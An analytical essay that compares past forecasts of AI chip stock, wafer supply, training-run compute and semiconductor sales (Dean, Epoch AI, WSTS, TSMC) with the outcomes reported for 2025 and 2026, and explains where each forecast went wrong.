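Epoch AI put cumulative sales at roughly 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, so Dean's forecast of 18 million was 10% too low. His forecast of the total was more accurate than the growth rate behind it. The table uses Epoch AI's quarterly estimates up to September 2025. *Ranked*, Voronoi's chart of sales by chip designer, shows about 4.5 million H100e for the last quarter, which brings the year-end total to 21 million.

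| H100e | Dean | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stock, end of 2023 | 4 million | 1.6 million |
| Stock, end of 2024 | 8.5 million | 6.9 million |
| Stock, March 2025 | 10 million | 9.6 million |
| Stock, end of 2025 | 18 million | 20–21 million |
| Made or sold in 2024 | 5 million | 5.3 million |
| Made or sold in 2025 | 11 million | 13–14 million |
| Growth of the stock in 2025 | 2.1x | about 3x |

His high starting estimate offset his low growth rate. Had he started from 6.9 million H100e and kept his own growth rate for 2025, he would have predicted 14.6 million, 27% below the outcome of 20 million. His starting stock was 1.6 million too high, and his production forecast was about 2 million too low. He also subtracted about 1.5 million H100e for old chips leaving service, which Epoch AI does not do.

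His high estimate of the starting stock accounts for part of his low growth rate, because the same production adds a smaller percentage to a larger stock. Before retirements, his 11 million new H100e would have multiplied a stock of 8.5 million by 2.3, but a stock of 6.9 million by 2.6.

The excess came from older chips. Dean assumed that about 2 million H100e existed before 2023, equivalent to more than six million A100s. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 0.7 million A100s in 2022. Its data omit sales before 2022, and Google's chips until late 2022, but these omissions are unlikely to explain so large a difference. Dean had checked his estimates for the largest owners against Epoch AI's 2024 ranges, which put Google and Amazon at 400,000 to 1.4 million H100e each at the start of that year. Those ranges now look high too, since Epoch AI's later table shows only 1.6 million H100e sold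 worldwide in 2022 and 2023.

A 10% gap in the total is too small to prove much. Epoch AI's 90% ranges for individual chips mostly span a factor of about two. In January 2026, You and colleagues changed their assumptions about Google's chips, which raised the estimated computing power of those chips by 36% and the world total by about 5%. The difference between growth of 2.1x and 3x is harder to attribute to errors in the estimates.

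### Which factor was too low

Dean's forecast for 2025 was probably too low because he underestimated growth in chip area, not chip efficiency. A Blackwell chip has about 1.2 times the computing power of an H100 for the same area, close to the average of 1.22 that Dean projected for 2025, and many other chips sold that year had less. At his projected efficiency, factories had to make the equivalent of at least 10.7 million H100-sized chips to reach 13 million H100 equivalents of computing power. That means chip area grew at least 1.9x from his figure for 2024, compared with the 1.64x in his table.

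His mistake seems to have been dividing by 1.2 to allow for manufacturing difficulty. TSMC nearly doubled its CoWoS capacity in 2025, as he expected, and packaging yields later rose above 98%. Without that division, he would have predicted a doubling of chip area, which is very close to what happened.

Dean also underestimated spending on AI data centres, projecting a total of $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI expected AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, a year earlier than he had projected, though the two totals may not cover exactly the same items.

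### The forecast for 2026 and 2027

Epoch AI's latest figures for 2026 include growth rates and individual suppliers' shipments but no world total, so the total has to be calculated. If quarterly sales grew 2.5x a year from 4.5 million H100 equivalents in late 2025, the world's stock reached about 43 million by the end of September 2026 and will reach about 54 million by the end of the year.

Other evidence fits this estimate. Epoch AI reported in November that computing capacity had grown 2.6x in a year. If that growth rate is for the stock in September, it also implies 43 million. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs reached 2 million H100e in the third quarter, about 2.5 times Epoch AI's estimate for a year earlier. In May, Epoch AI expected the world's capacity to grow two- to threefold in 2026, which implies 40 to 60 million.

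Dean's forecast of 40 million H100e for the end of 2026 is therefore probably about a quarter too low, and the total passed that level around September. The high starting estimate no longer helps the forecast much, because chips sold before 2024 are now a tiny part of the total. His forecast of 100 million for the end of 2027 could still be right, but only if growth slows sharply. It would require sales of about 46 million H100e that year, 1.4 times the estimate for 2026.

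### The claim that wafers would not run short

Dean also wrote that wafer production was "very unlikely" to limit AI chip production over the next three years. He estimated that TSMC made 2.5 million N5 and N3 wafers in 2023, enough for 70 million working chips the size of an H100. AI used about 2 million, or 3%. He calculated that even if that number doubled every year and TSMC added no capacity, AI would use no more than about 40% of the wafers by 2027, though four doublings from his figures give 46%. If capacity grew 15% a year, as he expected, the share would be 26%.

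The forecast's arithmetic was good, since doubling twice from 2023 gives 11% in 2025, within the 10% to 12% that Epoch AI later estimated. But N3 wafers were scarce by early 2026, within a year of the forecast.

He had added N5 and N3 capacity together, although a chip designed for one node cannot simply be made on the other. His own figures suggested a shortage of N3 wafers, because he expected Nvidia's Rubin chips to use that node. N3 supplied about 38% of advanced wafers in late 2025. If AI chips used 26% of all advanced wafers, all from N3, they would need more than two thirds of that node's output, which phone makers also wanted.

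He also relied on spare capacity. According to reports at the time, some of TSMC's advanced lines were running at only 70% of capacity, but this was due to the same slump in the phone and PC markets that had led TSMC to cut its capital spending.

Production has exceeded his totals, so the mistake has not yet made them too high. The mistake matters more for 2027, when he expected chip area to grow another 1.6x. He predicted that wafers would slow the growth of chip production to about 1.25x a year, but only after 2027.

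### From the stock to one developer

Dean's figures for the leading developer also combine a high starting point with low growth. He put OpenAI at 460,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and expected the leader's computing power to grow 3.4x a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 386,000 at that date and 1.7 million a year later, a 4.4x increase. If growth was steady, the average for 2025 would be about 0.9 million, close to the 1 million Dean projected. He expected the leader to spend $16 billion on computing in 2025 and $40 billion in 2026. OpenAI spent $16.3 billion in 2025 and planned to spend $50 billion in 2026.

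His forecast of training runs was less accurate. He predicted that the leading company would finish a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP by May 2025 and one of 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP by February 2026. The largest run with a public estimate is still Grok 4's training run, which used half as much compute as the first of these. Grok 4 was released in July 2025. He assumed that 40% of the company's chips would be used for training runs, but OpenAI's final training runs used about a tenth of its research compute in 2024.

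### Epoch AI's chip estimate for 2030

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a 2024 study for Epoch AI, Sevilla, Besiroglu, Cottier and colleagues estimated how many chips a developer could gather for one training run at the end of the decade. They too expected packaging and HBM to limit production, and considered growth of 30% to 100% a year in the number of AI chips. After allowing for chips used by rival developers or to serve customers, they estimated that a single run could use 100 million H100e, with a range of 20 million to 400 million.

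It is too early to judge that forecast, but we can calculate the growth it now requires. The table assumes that the developer uses 20% of the world's AI compute and that the stock is 54 million H100e at the end of 2026.

| Part of the developer's chips in one run | World stock needed in 2030 | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| All | 500 million H100e | 1.7x |
| Half | 1 billion H100e | 2.1x |
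| 12%, the estimate for OpenAI in 2025 | 4.2 billion H100e | 3.0x |

Chip supply is so far growing fast enough for the first two rows. The third would require the stock of chips to keep growing for four more years as fast as it did in 2025, while sales have been growing 2.5x. How developers divide their chips matters as much as how many chips exist, as with the forecast of training runs in AI 2027.

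Demand has also moved towards the top of the study's range, since the TSMC projection that Lee reported implies 82% annual growth in wafers for AI accelerators.

### Industry forecasts of sales

WSTS has a much longer record of forecasts than anyone who predicts AI compute. Each autumn, when it has about three quarters of the current year's sales data, it publishes a forecast for the next calendar year.

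| Year | Autumn forecast from the year before | Sales | Error in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $490 billion | $412 billion | 19% too high |
| 2020 | $433 billion | $440 billion | 2% too low |
| 2021 | $469 billion | $556 billion | 16% too low |
| 2022 | $602 billion | $574 billion | 5% too high |
| 2023 | $557 billion | $527 billion | 6% too high |
| 2024 | $588 billion | $631 billion | 7% too low |
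| 2025 | $697 billion | $796 billion | 12% too low |
| 2026 | $975 billion | $1,803 billion (latest forecast) | 46% too low |

From 2019 to 2025, WSTS's sales forecasts were off by about 9% on average. Adding 6%, the average growth rate since 2000, to the previous year's sales would have given an average error of about 12%. WSTS's detailed knowledge of the industry therefore reduced the error by only about a quarter, although the 6% rule has a small advantage because it uses the previous year's final sales figure, which WSTS did not have.

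The largest forecast errors came when demand changed suddenly and fabs could not adjust: in the memory glut of 2019, the pandemic boom of 2021 and the memory shortage of 2026. If memory prices had stayed at their 2025 level, sales in 2026 would be about $1,044 billion, only 7% above the WSTS forecast.

TSMC's long-range forecast was no more accurate. In May 2026, Lee reported that the company had raised its estimate of the world chip market in 2030 from $1 trillion to more than $1.5 trillion, with AI and high-performance computing making up 55%. By WSTS's latest figures, the market will pass the new estimate in 2026, four years early. At constant memory prices, the 2026 market would be $1,044 billion, above only the old estimate. Reaching $1.5 trillion by 2030 from that level would require growth of 9.5% a year, so the new estimate may still be sensible as a forecast of volume.

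Forecasts for AI chips have moved in the same direction. TechInsights' *Narrative* (2026) forecast that sales of AI processors and accelerators would grow about 1.3x a year, from $220 billion in 2025 to more than $500 billion by 2028, a year sooner than the firm had previously forecast. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing power each year, AI compute would grow about 1.8x a year, well below the rate since 2024. Either the firm expects growth to slow markedly, or its forecast is still too low.

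### Technology, demand or capacity

The table collects the results.

| Forecast | Method | Prediction | Outcome | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | Trend in computation per dollar | 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second for $1,000 by 2030 | Reached in 2020 | Technology: the move to graphics processors |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Accelerating trend in computation per dollar | 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> for $1,000 in 2019 | More than 1,000 times too high | Technology: growth slowed |
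| Cotra, 2020 | Price trend and assumed budget | Largest run of 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 2025 | About 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Price and budget errors cancelled out |
| Dean, 2025 | Chip efficiency and chip production | 18 million H100e at end of 2025 | 20–21 million | Low production, partly offset by a high start |
| Dean, 2025 | Same | 40 million H100e at end of 2026 | Probably about 54 million | Demand, and faster growth in packaging |
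| Dean, 2025 | AI's share of N5 and N3 wafers | No wafer shortage for three years | N3 short within a year | Capacity: fabs not built, and two nodes treated as one |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2024 | Growth in packaging and HBM | 20–400 million H100e for one run in 2030 | Open | – |
| WSTS, 2025 | Industry estimates | $975 billion of sales in 2026 | About $1.8 trillion | Demand for memory that fabs could not meet |
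| TSMC, 2026 | Market estimate | $1.5 trillion of sales in 2030 | Probably passed in 2026 | Same |

Wrong assumptions about technological progress caused the biggest errors, but only in forecasts spanning decades. Kurzweil assumed growth of 2.7x a year, while the actual rate was 1.3x. That difference compounds to a factor of about two after one year and more than a thousand after ten. Over a year or two, forecasters can learn most of what they need to know about the technology from product roadmaps. Nvidia had already announced Blackwell's speed when Dean wrote his forecast, and his estimate of chip efficiency proved accurate.

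Demand and capacity decisions account for most of the short-range error, and they are hard to separate because chip makers decide how much to build by forecasting demand. They therefore tend to make the same mistakes as outside forecasters. Dean expected TSMC to be cautious about packaging because the company forecast that AI demand would grow only about 50% a year. In January 2026, TSMC told investors that it expected revenue from AI accelerators to grow by a mid-to-high 50s percentage each year from 2024 to 2029, up from the mid-40s percentage it had forecast a year earlier.

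Unexpected demand makes a forecast of H100e too low when suppliers can expand within a year, as with packaging, but mainly makes a forecast of revenue too low when they cannot, as with ordinary memory.

All the short-range forecasts for 2025 and 2026, except those of training runs, were too low. These forecasts all cover the same boom, so they are not independent and give little reason to expect that the next one will also be too low. WSTS's forecasts for 2019, 2022 and 2023 were too high, and most of the AI forecasts have never covered a year in which demand fell.
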